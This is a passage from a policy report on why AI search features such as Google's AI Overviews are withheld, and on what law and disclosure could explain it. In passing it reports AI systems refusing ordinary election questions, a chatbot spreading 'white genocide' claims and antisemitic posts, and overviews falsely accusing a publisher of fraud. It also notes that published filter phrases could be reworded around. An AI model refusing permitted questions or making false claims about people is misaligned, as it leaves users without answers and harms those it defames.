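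| 40 | Very large platforms and search engines | Data and explanations for regulators; data for approved researchers | Yes, on request |
| 42 | Very large platforms and search engines | Published reports on risks, countermeasures and audits | Yes, but perhaps only in outline |

Under Article 14 of the DSA, a company's terms must describe any restrictions on "information provided by the recipients of the service", including the automated tools that enforce them. Recipients include people who use a service to look for information, so a lawyer could argue that a search query is information provided by a recipient and that a filter on sensitive queries restricts it. But the article is mainly about moderating content, and a search engine that returns links has still accepted the query. The argument would be stronger against an outright refusal than against a results page without an AI overview.

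Article 17 covers hosting services, which store material for their users. If YouTube hides a video for breaking its rules, for example, it must give the uploader a statement of reasons. Google has no uploader to inform when it shows no overview. Lawyers also disagree about whether a search engine is a hosting service. In *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, a legal opinion for Germany's media authorities, Oster and Busch (2026) conclude that search engines belong in a category of their own.

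Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, the software that suggests or prioritises information. It does not apply to search engines, which limits its use here. The DSA's definition of a recommender system covers results that follow a user's search, but only on an online platform. Yet Article 38 requires very large search engines to offer a version without profiling "in addition to" meeting the requirements of Article 27, which do not apply to them. Oster and Busch attribute this to careless drafting, since negotiators added search engines to the law late, and they think Article 38 should apply anyway. If it does, it would give searchers a choice about personalisation, but it would not require search engines to explain why an answer is missing.

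Article 5 of an older EU law, the Platform-to-Business Regulation, requires search engines to describe the main parameters that determine ranking and how much each one counts. The rule is meant to benefit businesses with websites, and Google could argue that an AI overview is its own text and not a ranked result. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation, but Oster and Busch report that a compromise text of April 2026 kept Article 5.

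Articles 34 and 35 are much more relevant to the trigger decision. The provider of a very large search engine must assess the systemic risks that arise from the engine's design and algorithms at least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact. These include risks to freedom of information, media pluralism, elections, public health and children. The provider must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks, while considering how the measures affect fundamental rights.

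A rule against AI answers on elections or self-harm would be such a measure. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections encourage services to direct voters to official information, as a deflection does. A proper assessment would weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the loss of a useful one. It would also cover the effects on these risks of a system that removes overviews because earlier searchers ignored them. Such removals are not safety measures, but the system is part of how the service works.

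Article 42 requires the company to publish its risk assessment and its list of countermeasures within three months of receiving an independent auditor's yearly report. The public version may leave out confidential information and details that would make the service less secure, but the regulators get the full version. The article doesn't specify how precisely the company must describe each measure, so a sentence like Google's existing one about sensitive topics might be enough.

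Article 40 offers the most direct way to find out why an answer is missing. The Commission or the regulator in the company's home country can require a very large search engine to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. Non-commercial researchers can request internal data, but only to study systemic risks or the measures against them. They could ask how many queries on a subject reached each step between the query and the page. AlgorithmWatch explains that national regulators can mediate if a company refuses, for instance to protect commercial secrets. Google's European search business is in Ireland, so the Irish regulator makes the final decision on requests to Google.

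### Whether the DSA covers AI-written text

All of this assumes that the DSA applies to AI answers, which is uncertain. The law regulates intermediaries, which are services that transmit or store what other people provide. Oster and Busch argue that an AI answer is normally the provider's own content, because the software condenses, rewords and mixes its sources. They include even a bullet-point summary of a single Wikipedia article, since the summary doesn't exist in that form in the original. A clearly marked quotation would be an exception. On this view, the DSA doesn't govern the text of an overview, and its limits on liability don't apply to that text either.

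Oster and Busch also give arguments for the opposite view. The DSA's definition of a search engine allows results "in any format". AI Overviews and AI Mode link to websites and depend on Google's ordinary crawling, indexing and ranking, so Google Search is still a search engine with them added. Two related EU laws define a search engine without requiring it to be an intermediary. The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and legislators would probably have included AI search if they had foreseen it. Oster and Busch still expect that companies could challenge enforcement on this point, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle it.

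The dispute matters less for missing answers than for false ones, because Article 34 covers the design and functioning of the service. Deciding whether to place AI text above the links is part of how Google Search functions, whoever counts as the author of the text. That argument doesn't work for a stand-alone chatbot, which has no results page. According to press reports that Oster and Busch cite, the Commission was considering whether to classify ChatGPT as a very large search engine. They see the review of the DSA, due by November 2027, as the earliest realistic chance to clarify the law.

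The EU's AI Act doesn't require platforms to disclose that they have withheld an AI answer. Hartung's *Auch die KI hat ihre Grenzen* explains that since 2 August 2026 companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or with certain AI-made content. That duty doesn't cover a results page without an AI answer, because there is nothing on it to label.

### Complaints and investigations in the EU

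Most complaints so far have been about AI answers that platforms show rather than ones they withhold. In September 2025 an alliance of campaign groups, associations and media organisations complained about AI Overviews to the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator responsible for the DSA. They called the feature a "traffic killer" for independent media. AlgorithmWatch, one of the complainants, argued that the DSA required Google to assess the risks before the launch. Google says it has assessed them, but AlgorithmWatch could not find out how.

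Google may have withheld more AI overviews because of the complaint. According to AlgorithmWatch, Google had claimed it would not show overviews on news or politics. Searches about the German government still easily produced them in September, but they were less common in later tests. AlgorithmWatch suggests the complaint as a possible reason but accepts that there could be another. It gives no counts, so the drop could also be due to different queries.

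AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first requests in late October 2025, when researchers' right to internal data took effect after a 20-month delay. It asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the AI overview. The answer would show how overviews affect publishers, but not when Google withholds an overview. Researchers could use the same procedure to ask about that.

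The Commission has also focused on what AI answers contain and whom they harm. In March 2024 it used the DSA to ask Google Search, Bing and six platforms how they were handling the risks of generative AI, including false information reaching voters. Two months later it legally required Microsoft to provide documents about Bing's AI features. In December 2025 it opened a competition investigation into Google's use of publishers' material for AI Overviews and AI Mode.

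That investigation was still gathering evidence in autumn 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, reports that the groups submitted evidence from Google's French launch on 22 July, and that a fine could reach 10 percent of Google's global annual revenue. The Commission had also asked publishers whether Google's opt-out from AI search was useful to them, with replies due by 28 August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*.

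Another case concerns the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest technology companies can use their market power. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026), the European Commission found that Google Search ranks Google's own services, such as flight and shopping comparison, more favourably than those of competitors. The finding does not cover AI Overviews, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*. If the Commission extended the finding to AI Overviews, Google might have to move or change them, but it would not have to explain why one is missing.

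Publishers usually want Google to show fewer AI overviews or pay them for the ones it shows. Google could satisfy some of these complaints by withholding more answers on news and politics, and the competition cases would not require it to tell searchers that it was doing so.

### Germany's Interstate Media Treaty

A German rule for media intermediaries may be the best fit for withheld answers. The Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among Germany's 16 states, defines a media intermediary as a service that gathers, selects and presents other people's journalism without combining it into a single offering of its own. Search engines normally qualify. The main duties apply to intermediaries with at least a million users a month in Germany.

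Section 93 of the treaty requires an intermediary to publish the central criteria by which it gathers, selects and presents content, how it weights them, and how its algorithms work. This information must be easy to find and always available. The intermediary must also announce changes to the criteria promptly. Google's explainer on AI Overviews has no record of changes. Unlike the DSA's duty to give reasons, the duty in Section 93 applies even when no one has had a post removed. Section 94 bars intermediaries with a strong influence on the visibility of journalism from systematically discriminating against particular outlets without good reason.

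However, both sections concern other people's journalism. Oster and Busch therefore argue that the rules for intermediaries don't cover the text of an AI answer, which is the company's own content. In their view, the rules do cover links that only suggest further reading, but not links that support a particular sentence, like a reference in an essay, because those are part of the answer. Oster and Busch think it would make sense to apply the transparency rule to the text as well, but German courts are reluctant to extend a law beyond its wording when it restricts people's rights.

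There is still a good argument that Section 93 covers the trigger decision. An overview puts links to some publishers at the top of the page and pushes the ordinary results down. On a phone it often fills the visible screen, according to heise online's *AI Overviews*. Showing an overview therefore greatly changes how Google presents journalism, and a description of Google's criteria would be incomplete without the conditions for showing one. But the treaty requires only the "central" criteria, so Google could say that overviews appear when they are useful and reliable, and leave out any rule on particular topics.

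German regulators have begun to apply the treaty to AI search. In mid-January 2026, two state media authorities opened proceedings against Google and the AI search company Perplexity. heise online names North Rhine-Westphalia's authority as one of the two, but Hartung attributes the Google case to the authority for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein. Hartung is more likely to be right, because that authority had already brought a discrimination case against Google, which the European Audiovisual Observatory describes.

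The authorities' joint licensing and supervision commission, known as ZAK, ruled against both Google and Perplexity. Digital Policy Alert's *Commission on Licensing and Supervision issued decision finding German media law applicable* dates the Perplexity decision to 14 July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*, ZAK found that Google had broken transparency and discrimination rules because its own summaries push down links to journalism. It found that Perplexity had not published the required information or named a representative in Germany. The rulings took effect immediately, and each company had a month to appeal.

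ZAK regards the two companies as content providers for the text of their answers and as intermediaries for the links. Its chairman, Thorsten Schmiege, said that anyone who controls whether people find content "through the selection and placement of links" must be open about it. Hartung reports that the companies must now supply the missing information and stop obstructing journalistic providers.

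The Google ruling could make missing answers easier to explain but also more common. Its transparency part could lead Google to publish at least some of its conditions for showing an overview. Its other part concerns overviews pushing down journalism, and the simplest way for Google to stop that is to show fewer overviews on news searches. German searchers might then get fewer answers, with only a general description of the reasons.

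Google also disputes that the German authorities have jurisdiction and points instead to the Commission and Ireland. It has some support from a 2023 case about an Austrian law, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state can't impose general duties on a whole category of online services based in other member states. The German authorities can reply that EU law leaves the protection of media diversity to the member states. Oster and Busch think this lets the states legislate on AI search, but they expect conflicts over jurisdiction if the Commission applies the DSA to the same products.

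### The United Kingdom and Switzerland

In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. This status lets the CMA set rules for Google's conduct, and it covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini app. The requirement behind Google's opt-out for site owners affects whether Google shows an AI answer only indirectly, by changing which pages the answer can use.

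In January 2026 the CMA also proposed requiring Google to rank results fairly, including in its AI features, and to explain to businesses how it ranks them. Such a rule could help a website that Google leaves out of an overview, but it would not help a searcher who gets no overview.

The CMA's investigative powers are broader. Under the Act, it can require a company to provide information and carry out a specified test, so it could make Google run matched pairs of queries and record which step blocked each withheld answer. The public would learn the result only if the CMA published it.

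Another British law, the Online Safety Act 2023, is more relevant to dangerous topics. It requires search services to publish a statement on how they protect users from illegal content and children from harmful material, such as content that encourages suicide. If Google withholds AI answers for that purpose, the practice arguably belongs in the statement, though the Act doesn't require a list of the affected queries.

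Switzerland has no comparable law yet. In October 2025 its government published a draft law for large communication platforms and search engines and invited comments until February 2026. The draft would require platforms to give reasons when they remove a post or block an account, but this would not help someone whose search returned no AI answer. It would also give researchers access to data. If the final law covers Bing and its AI summaries, researchers like the Swiss referendum team could ask Microsoft why the summaries had disappeared.

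### The United States

American law makes it harder to compel companies to explain such decisions, because the First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered laws from Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms moderate posts. The majority wrote that selecting and arranging other people's posts in a feed is a form of expression. The Court sent both cases back without upholding or striking down either law, because the lower courts had not examined the full range of services and activities the laws covered.

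Both laws also required platforms to explain individual removals. The Court told the lower courts to ask whether this requirement would "unduly burden" the platforms' expression, a test that comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. The Court did not consider the laws' more general disclosure rules, such as a duty to publish moderation standards. It therefore remains open whether a state can require a search engine to publish its criteria for AI answers.

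The moderation rules in Florida's law protect material that a user has posted, so they don't reach Google's AI answers, even though the law counts search engines as social media platforms. Article 17 of the DSA has the same limitation.

*Moody* also left open how far the First Amendment protects decisions made by software. The majority did not rule on feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, without any standards for content. Dropping an overview only because past searchers ignored it would resemble running such a feed. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company is still expressing itself when it lets an AI tool choose what to remove. If Google's software learns from clicks when to show an overview, its decisions might therefore get less protection than a topic rule that Google's staff wrote.

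Later in 2024, a federal appeals court blocked the part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express opinions on controversial subjects. A duty to publish answer rates would have a better chance of surviving a challenge, since a rate is a fact. But someone would still have to decide which queries count as political or sensitive, and a company could object to being made to adopt those labels.

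No federal statute requires a search engine to publish its policy on AI answers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so it could take action against Google for lying about its policy. But Google's public statement describes only a goal, which is hard to prove false.

A July 2025 executive order requires language models that the federal government buys to be ideologically neutral. It lets suppliers disclose any ideological judgements through documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives). The order could cover the models behind America.gov, the government chatbot that refused to answer some people's questions about the 2020 election. It doesn't cover Google's public search page.

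States have passed narrower rules. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to publish how they respond to users who express suicidal thoughts. This is close to a disclosure rule for one sensitive topic, but it covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs, so it probably doesn't apply to AI Mode. Another California law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. Neither law requires a company to disclose when it withholds answers to political or ordinary health questions.

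### Liability as a reason to withhold

In January 2026 a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary found that Google's AI Overviews connected them with fraud. The search combined a company name with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. One overview began with "yes" and stated that the company was known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publishers to other firms, though none of the cited pages made that connection.

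In LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts granted the publishers an interim injunction. The judgment is dated 28 May 2026, but *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) dates the ruling to 12 June. The court prohibited most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and rejected the rest of the claims. The Decoder reports that Google said it would appeal, so the ruling may be overturned.

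Google had relied on earlier German rulings under which a search engine has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court held that those rulings apply to lists of other people's pages, whereas an overview is Google's own statement, with its own wording, structure and conclusions. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) observes that the case involved an ordinary falsehood but an unusual theory of liability. The court added that Google can check an overview against the pages it draws on. It also rejected the argument that users know they should verify AI answers themselves.

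The court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains. But once a complaint arrives, Google must investigate even violations that are not obvious. The publishers had complained on 2 February, and a similar overview still appeared on 10 February. Other German courts are moving in the same direction. A Frankfurt court said that false AI statements about companies can amount to anti-competitive obstruction, according to heise online.

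One of the court's reasons was that people need search engines to find anything on the web but can manage without overviews. Google can therefore remove a risky overview and still offer a working search engine. Liability encourages it to do so, because the publishers could sue over the false answer, while a searcher who gets no answer has hardly any legal claim.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose an overview is worth *v* to Google, *p* is the probability that it contains a false statement somebody could sue over, and *L* is the average cost to Google when it does. Google gains from showing the overview only if

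*v* > *pL*

As an invented example, if *v* is one cent and *L* is €100, Google should withhold any overview with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an error. *L* is low here because it is an average, and most such statements never lead to a complaint. If a court ruling raises *L* to €1,000, the limit falls to 1 in 100,000. Google would then also withhold every overview whose chance of error lies between the two limits, even though at least 9,999 in 10,000 of them would have been free of such errors.

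Google could also check its drafts more carefully, which would lower *p* but take time and money. Checking makes sense when it costs less than the overview is worth. For rare queries about small companies, blocking the name or the accusation may be cheaper. The formula includes the answer's value to Google but not its full value to the searcher, who may be trying to find out whether a company is fraudulent.

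The legal pressure to withhold answers is strongest for searches that combine a person or company with an accusation, and weaker for searches about elections. Oster and Busch point out that German law does not generally require content providers to tell the truth, so false information about an upcoming vote may be legal. Liability is therefore a poor explanation for missing overviews about German election polls, but it could explain why overviews are missing for a politician's alleged crimes. It may also explain why ChatGPT blocked the name of Brian Hood, the Australian mayor.

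By the time of the judgment in the Munich case, Google showed a different overview for the same search, warning readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm of a similar kind. Google could evidently correct its answer rather than just withhold it, at least when the complainant had lawyers.

According to Oster and Busch, if an AI answer counts as the company's own content, current law makes the company liable for it, even though no human controls the text, but exempts the company from the transparency duties of an intermediary. They think the company should have the transparency duties instead of the liability. The current combination is particularly unhelpful for missing answers, because it gives a company a reason to withhold them and no clear duty to disclose that it has done so.

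An auditor could test whether the ruling has changed Google's behaviour by searching for company names in matched pairs, once with an accusing word and once with a neutral one, such as the German words for "scam" and "address". The auditor would run the same searches from Germany and from Austria, which shares the language but where the Munich court's ruling has no direct force. If Google had added a filter for Germany alone, the gap between how often accusing and neutral searches return AI answers would be wider there. Equal gaps would be harder to interpret, because Google might apply one rule to all German-language searches or might have changed nothing. Results saved from before May 2026 would help distinguish between these explanations.

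## What a useful disclosure would contain

The law requires little explanation of missing AI answers, so companies mostly decide for themselves how much to give. Google's critics agree that it should explain more, but some also want it to withhold more. Xu and colleagues ask for clearer public policies on when AI Overviews appear and why, measurable performance targets for each category of query, and real support for independent audits. They also want Google to limit overviews more carefully where errors are likely or could do serious harm. *How AI summaries limit civil society diversity*, by Hofmann of the German HIV organisation Deutsche Aidshilfe, asks for transparent selection criteria and independent oversight. Hofmann would prefer platforms to drop separate AI summaries on sensitive topics, or at least to coordinate them with campaign groups and scientists.

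AlgorithmWatch complains that Google won't disclose its criteria for showing overviews. Matthias Spielkamp, AlgorithmWatch's managing director, wants all providers of generative AI to explain how AI-written content is produced and to accept liability for it, Reuter reports. Greater liability would probably lead providers to withhold more answers, which would make an explanation more important.

These requests don't specify exactly what a company should publish. The table lists six possible disclosures, from least to most demanding. The costs are rough judgements.

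| Disclosure | Question it would answer | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| List of restricted topics | Is there a rule about this subject? | Low: drafting, upkeep, and complaints about the list |
| Notice on the results page | Why did this search get no AI answer? | Low to moderate: design, screen space, care with distressed users |
| Dated log of changes | Did a rule change, and when? | Moderate: staff time for every change |
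| Answer rates by category, country and language | Do some subjects get fewer answers? | Moderate: sorting queries, protecting privacy |
| Researcher interface with reason codes | What stopped each answer in a sample? | High: engineering, vetting users, preventing misuse |
| Inspection by an independent auditor | Are the other disclosures true, and who approved the rules? | Highest: fees, staff time, access to trade secrets |

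### Topics and notices

A list of topics has to be specific to be useful. Listing only "health" would mislead people, since Google answers most detailed health questions. If Google had published a category such as "the health of serving heads of government", people who searched for Trump and dementia in October 2025 would have had a likely explanation for the missing AI answer that didn't depend on his name. Each entry should also give examples just inside and just outside the category, the products and countries it covers, and what users see instead of an answer.

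Outsiders can test a listed category with matched pairs. In August 2024, when chatbot companies claimed to block election questions, AlgorithmWatch and the research firm CASM Technology asked Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot about German state elections. Marsh's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections* concluded that the companies were still falling short of their promises to act against false election information. Proving that a list leaves something out is harder, because even if an unlisted topic got far fewer answers than its comparison topic, the company could still blame poor sources or low engagement.

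A notice would explain why a particular answer was withheld. Google's existing notice gives no reason and rarely appears. When Common Sense Media used children's accounts to tell Google that someone had made or shared intimate images of the user, AI Overviews often disappeared, leaving only links. A child seeing those links couldn't tell whether Google had chosen to show only links or its software had failed.

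> **Invented specimen notice**
>
> **No AI answer because of a topic rule**
>
> We don't show AI answers about the health of serving heads of government in any country. This is not a technical fault, and the rule does not affect the search results below.
>
> *Read the rule · Report a mistake*

After a fault, the notice would instead read "The AI answer failed to load. Try again." If confidence was too low, it could read "We couldn't find enough reliable sources for an AI answer."

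Google should not put a notice on every page without an overview. Common Sense Media estimates that Google handles 14 billion searches a day, so a notice on 1 percent of them would appear 140 million times a day. People would soon ignore a notice that appeared on half of all pages. The notice is most useful when a rule or a fault removes an answer that would otherwise have appeared. For searches that suggest a personal crisis, a box of verified contacts is better than an explanation, because a person in distress might take a message about a restricted topic as a rebuke. Google can explain this practice in the public list.

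Repeated searches would expose some false notices. A fault notice should disappear when the user tries again later. A notice about a topic rule should still appear when the search is reworded, and it should appear for every comparable person. If the linked pages were equally good but low-confidence notices kept appearing for one party's politicians and not for their opponents, the company would probably be giving the wrong reason.

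### A dated log

*The Rise of AI Search* reports that AI answered 1 percent of Covid queries in 2024 and more than 66 percent in 2025, and interprets the rise as a clear policy shift. Google may have relaxed a rule about Covid, but it also changed its models and brought overviews to 222 more countries. A log would list these changes separately, with dates. It would also help after a complaint. Google told Common Sense Media that it had made changes to address some of the prompts in the tests, but the organisation had not verified those changes before publication.

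OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* are a partial example of such a log. In an entry dated 4 February 2026, OpenAI explained that it had reduced two of GPT-5.2's thinking-time settings because users preferred faster responses. It had also reduced a third by accident and was now restoring it. Readers of Google's explanation of the missing 2020 election result had no comparable record of what Google had intended. But OpenAI made the original change on 10 January and did not record it in the notes until 25 days later.

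The following log entry is an invented specimen about an earthquake in an invented city.

| Field | Invented specimen log entry |
|---|---|
| Took effect | 3 March 2027, 14:20 UTC |
| Published | 4 March 2027, 22:00 UTC |
| Products and places | AI Overviews and AI Mode; all countries and languages |
| Change | No AI answers about the number of deaths in the Port Alder earthquake |
| Type | Temporary topic rule |
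| Reason | Official counts conflict and change every hour |
| Expected effect | Answer rate for these queries falls from 62 percent to zero |
| Unintended effect | The filter also blocked general questions about earthquakes until 4 March, 21:20 UTC |
| Request from a government or other outside body | None |
| Review date | 10 March 2027 |

Stating the expected effect makes the entry testable. A crawler that ran a fixed list of earthquake questions every day would record the fall, as well as the 31 hours when the filter blocked too much. The review date makes it harder for a temporary rule to become permanent unnoticed.

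If answers on one topic suddenly disappeared and the log had no matching entry, outsiders would have reason to ask what was missing from the log. They would first need to rule out news events and new models as causes, so the log should also record when new models are introduced. Researchers should keep dated copies of the log, because a company could otherwise rewrite old entries unnoticed.

### Answer rates and reason codes

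Because questions get overviews far more often than keyword searches do, the company should publish separate rates for the two, with the number of searches each rate is based on. It should combine small groups to protect privacy, and mark countries where the feature isn't available instead of recording a rate of zero. The performance targets that Xu and colleagues want would make the rates easier to interpret, since a stricter standard for political answers could explain a lower rate.

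To let outsiders check the rates, Google could publish a random sample of the queries, leaving out any that might identify a person. Suppose it reported answering 60 percent of German health questions, but an auditor reran 400 from the sample and got answers to only 51 percent. The standard error would be about 2.5 percentage points, so chance would be unlikely to explain the gap. The auditor would still have to check that Google hadn't blocked the crawler or changed its system since calculating the rate.

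A researcher interface could go further and return the reason each answer was absent. With each results page, it would report whether the system decided to show an AI answer, a code for the reason, and which versions of the model and rules applied. Researchers could then count withheld answers directly instead of inferring them. In October 2026, they could have checked Google's explanation for the missing 2020 election result against these codes.

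Reason codes can mislead if the software stops at the first problem it finds. Suppose an answer has to pass a topic filter, a test of its sources and a prediction of whether users will want it:

answer shown = *T* × *S* × *E*

Each letter is 1 if the query passes that check and 0 if it fails. A query on a restricted topic with poor sources has *T* = 0 and *S* = 0. If the software stops at the first failure and the topic filter runs first, it returns the code "topic", although removing the topic rule would not bring the answer back. If the source test runs first, it returns "sources" and the topic rule stays hidden. The interface should therefore run all the checks and return every one that failed. That would take more computing time, especially if the software has to write a draft before it can check it, so the company could run the full set only on researchers' queries.

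Both teams that built large crawlers in 2026 asked for better access. Xu and colleagues needed substantial engineering to cover 40 days, and suggest interfaces designed for audits or formal data-sharing agreements. Hertweck, whose team lost most of its Bing data, wants structured access for researchers and a Swiss law that takes account of generative AI in search engines. Hertweck also told Swissinfo that the public needs to know how AI overviews are generated.

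Researchers could compare the interface's answers with those in ordinary browsers to see whether the company treats approved researchers differently. They could also check whether the codes fit the results of their own experiments. But a company could return the code "sources" for a query that a political rule had blocked, and an outsider who found mediocre sources couldn't disprove it.

### Inspection from inside

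An independent auditor with access to the company's logs and change history could check that code against what the software actually did. The auditor could also switch off a topic rule on a test copy of the system and grade the answers that appeared. If the withheld political answers were as accurate as the ones users see, low confidence would be a poor reason for withholding them. Outsiders can't run this test because they can only grade answers the platform shows.

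The auditor doesn't have to check every decision. If 300 missing answers picked at random all had the correct reason code, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the share of wrong codes at about 1 percent. The sample could still miss a rarely used rule about one politician, so the auditor should also read the full list of rules and search the change history for names and phrases.

The public would have to trust the auditor, whom the company might be paying. It would help if the auditor published its methods, its sample sizes and a list of any records the company refused to provide. Outside researchers could also give the auditor some queries they had already tested, without revealing the results. If the auditor's account of those queries didn't match the researchers' results, either the auditor or the researchers would have made a mistake, or the company would have supplied the wrong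 records. The DSA already requires yearly independent audits of the largest search engines, so these tests could be added to those audits.

### What companies already publish

Chatbot companies publish more about how their models should behave than Google does about its trigger decision. OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document, includes guidance on how its models should handle risky situations and sensitive topics. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that increasingly capable AI needs a clear public framework for its behaviour. OpenAI also lists changes to the Model Spec in release notes, which show that the update of 18 August 2026 added guidance on relationships with teenagers and a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

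*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how well OpenAI's models follow the company's Model Spec. It used 596 short test conversations, each with a written standard for a compliant reply. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. The tests cover 225 points, with fewer than three conversations per point on average, so they give only a rough idea of compliance with any one rule. They also use simple everyday requests and leave out attempts to trick the model. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies, and its own top score may partly result from grading replies like its own more favorably.

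High compliance would not rule out a filter outside the model. OpenAI's block on the name "David Mayer" was in the ChatGPT product, so a test of the model alone would have missed it. OpenAI came closer to disclosing a trigger decision in an October 2025 release note. It wrote that it sends sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to particular models, and that users can ask ChatGPT which model is active. The note discloses a category of content, how OpenAI handles it, and how users can find out.

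Anthropic's constitution describes the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have. The January 2026 version has a few absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make biological weapons, but it mostly explains how to weigh competing concerns, so outsiders can derive fewer firm predictions from it than from a list of rules. It does have a rule that Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. An AI Overview that silently fails to appear would not meet that standard, though Google's plain unavailability notice probably would.

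xAI, the company behind Grok, began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after the chatbot had repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. When Grok posted antisemitic messages that July, readers found a line in the published prompt that encouraged politically incorrect claims, and they could see when xAI deleted it. But xAI later attributed the episode to instructions in a separate piece of code, so the published prompt had not been the whole explanation.

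Developers' prompts can affect political answers in ways that are easy to miss. According to Swissinfo, a study by the universities of Oxford and Potsdam found evidence that one such prompt makes Grok lean against abortion. Researchers who have the text of a prompt can remove one line and compare the results. A search engine's prompt might explain less, because the trigger decision can stop an answer before the model receives any instructions.

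Google's rules for two older search features are a closer precedent. In September 2020, Google announced that it would remove autocomplete suggestions that could be read as claims for or against a candidate or party, or as claims about how to vote. The autocomplete rules gave outsiders a likely explanation when suggestions about the attempt on Trump's life were missing. Google's policy for featured snippets, the excerpts it places above ordinary results, lists restricted kinds of content and bars snippets that contradict expert consensus on matters of public interest. Google could write a similar policy for AI answers.

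### The case for secrecy

Disclosing the exact phrases and confidence thresholds that a platform uses to withhold answers would help people exploit them. Someone looking for dangerous information could reword a question to get past a filter, and a company with something to hide could publish contradictory pages until Google's confidence in an answer fell below the threshold. Disclosing the names of topics would help them much less, since anyone can find out with a few searches that a topic rarely gets answers. A platform could therefore publish its categories immediately and give the phrases and thresholds only to auditors, or release them after a year. For weapons and similar subjects, even examples close to the limit could help an attacker, so those categories should stay broad.

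Some systems have no list of sensitive topics to publish. Google may use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to give each query a sensitivity score. Its staff might be unable to name every subject that scores highly, but people chose the examples, wrote the instructions for labelling them, and set the score at which the system withholds an answer. The company can publish a summary of those instructions, with the measured answer rates and the classifier's error rate. Nobody can tell from the code how OpenAI's models will behave either, so that company describes the behaviour it wants and tests for it.

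In an emergency, a company may have to change its rules within hours, and it should not have to wait for a lawyer to approve a log entry before blocking false reports about an attack. It can act first and publish the entry within a day or two. Meta took more than two weeks to explain its block on questions about the shooting of Trump. A one-sentence notice on the first day would have taken little effort and revealed nothing useful to an attacker.

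Companies can also argue that choosing what to answer is an editorial decision, and that newspapers don't explain every story they leave out. This is a good argument against a law dictating those choices, and in the United States perhaps against some compulsory explanations. It is a weaker argument against voluntary disclosure. A company can use editorial judgement and still aim for neutrality, as Google says it does, but searchers can't tell whether it succeeds unless they know at least the categories and the answer rates.

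Pressure from governments is the hardest objection to answer. Once a list is public, politicians can demand that a company add subjects that embarrass them or remove ones their opponents want covered. A secret list offers some protection against this, but it also lets officials make the same demands in private. General categories help, because a government that wants to protect its own leader would have to ask for a rule covering leaders everywhere. The log can also record official requests, and Google has published counts of governments' removal requests since 2010. Some governments may forbid a company to disclose a request. If every other entry had "none" in the field for official requests, a blank would warn readers, but a court might treat it as an illegal disclosure.
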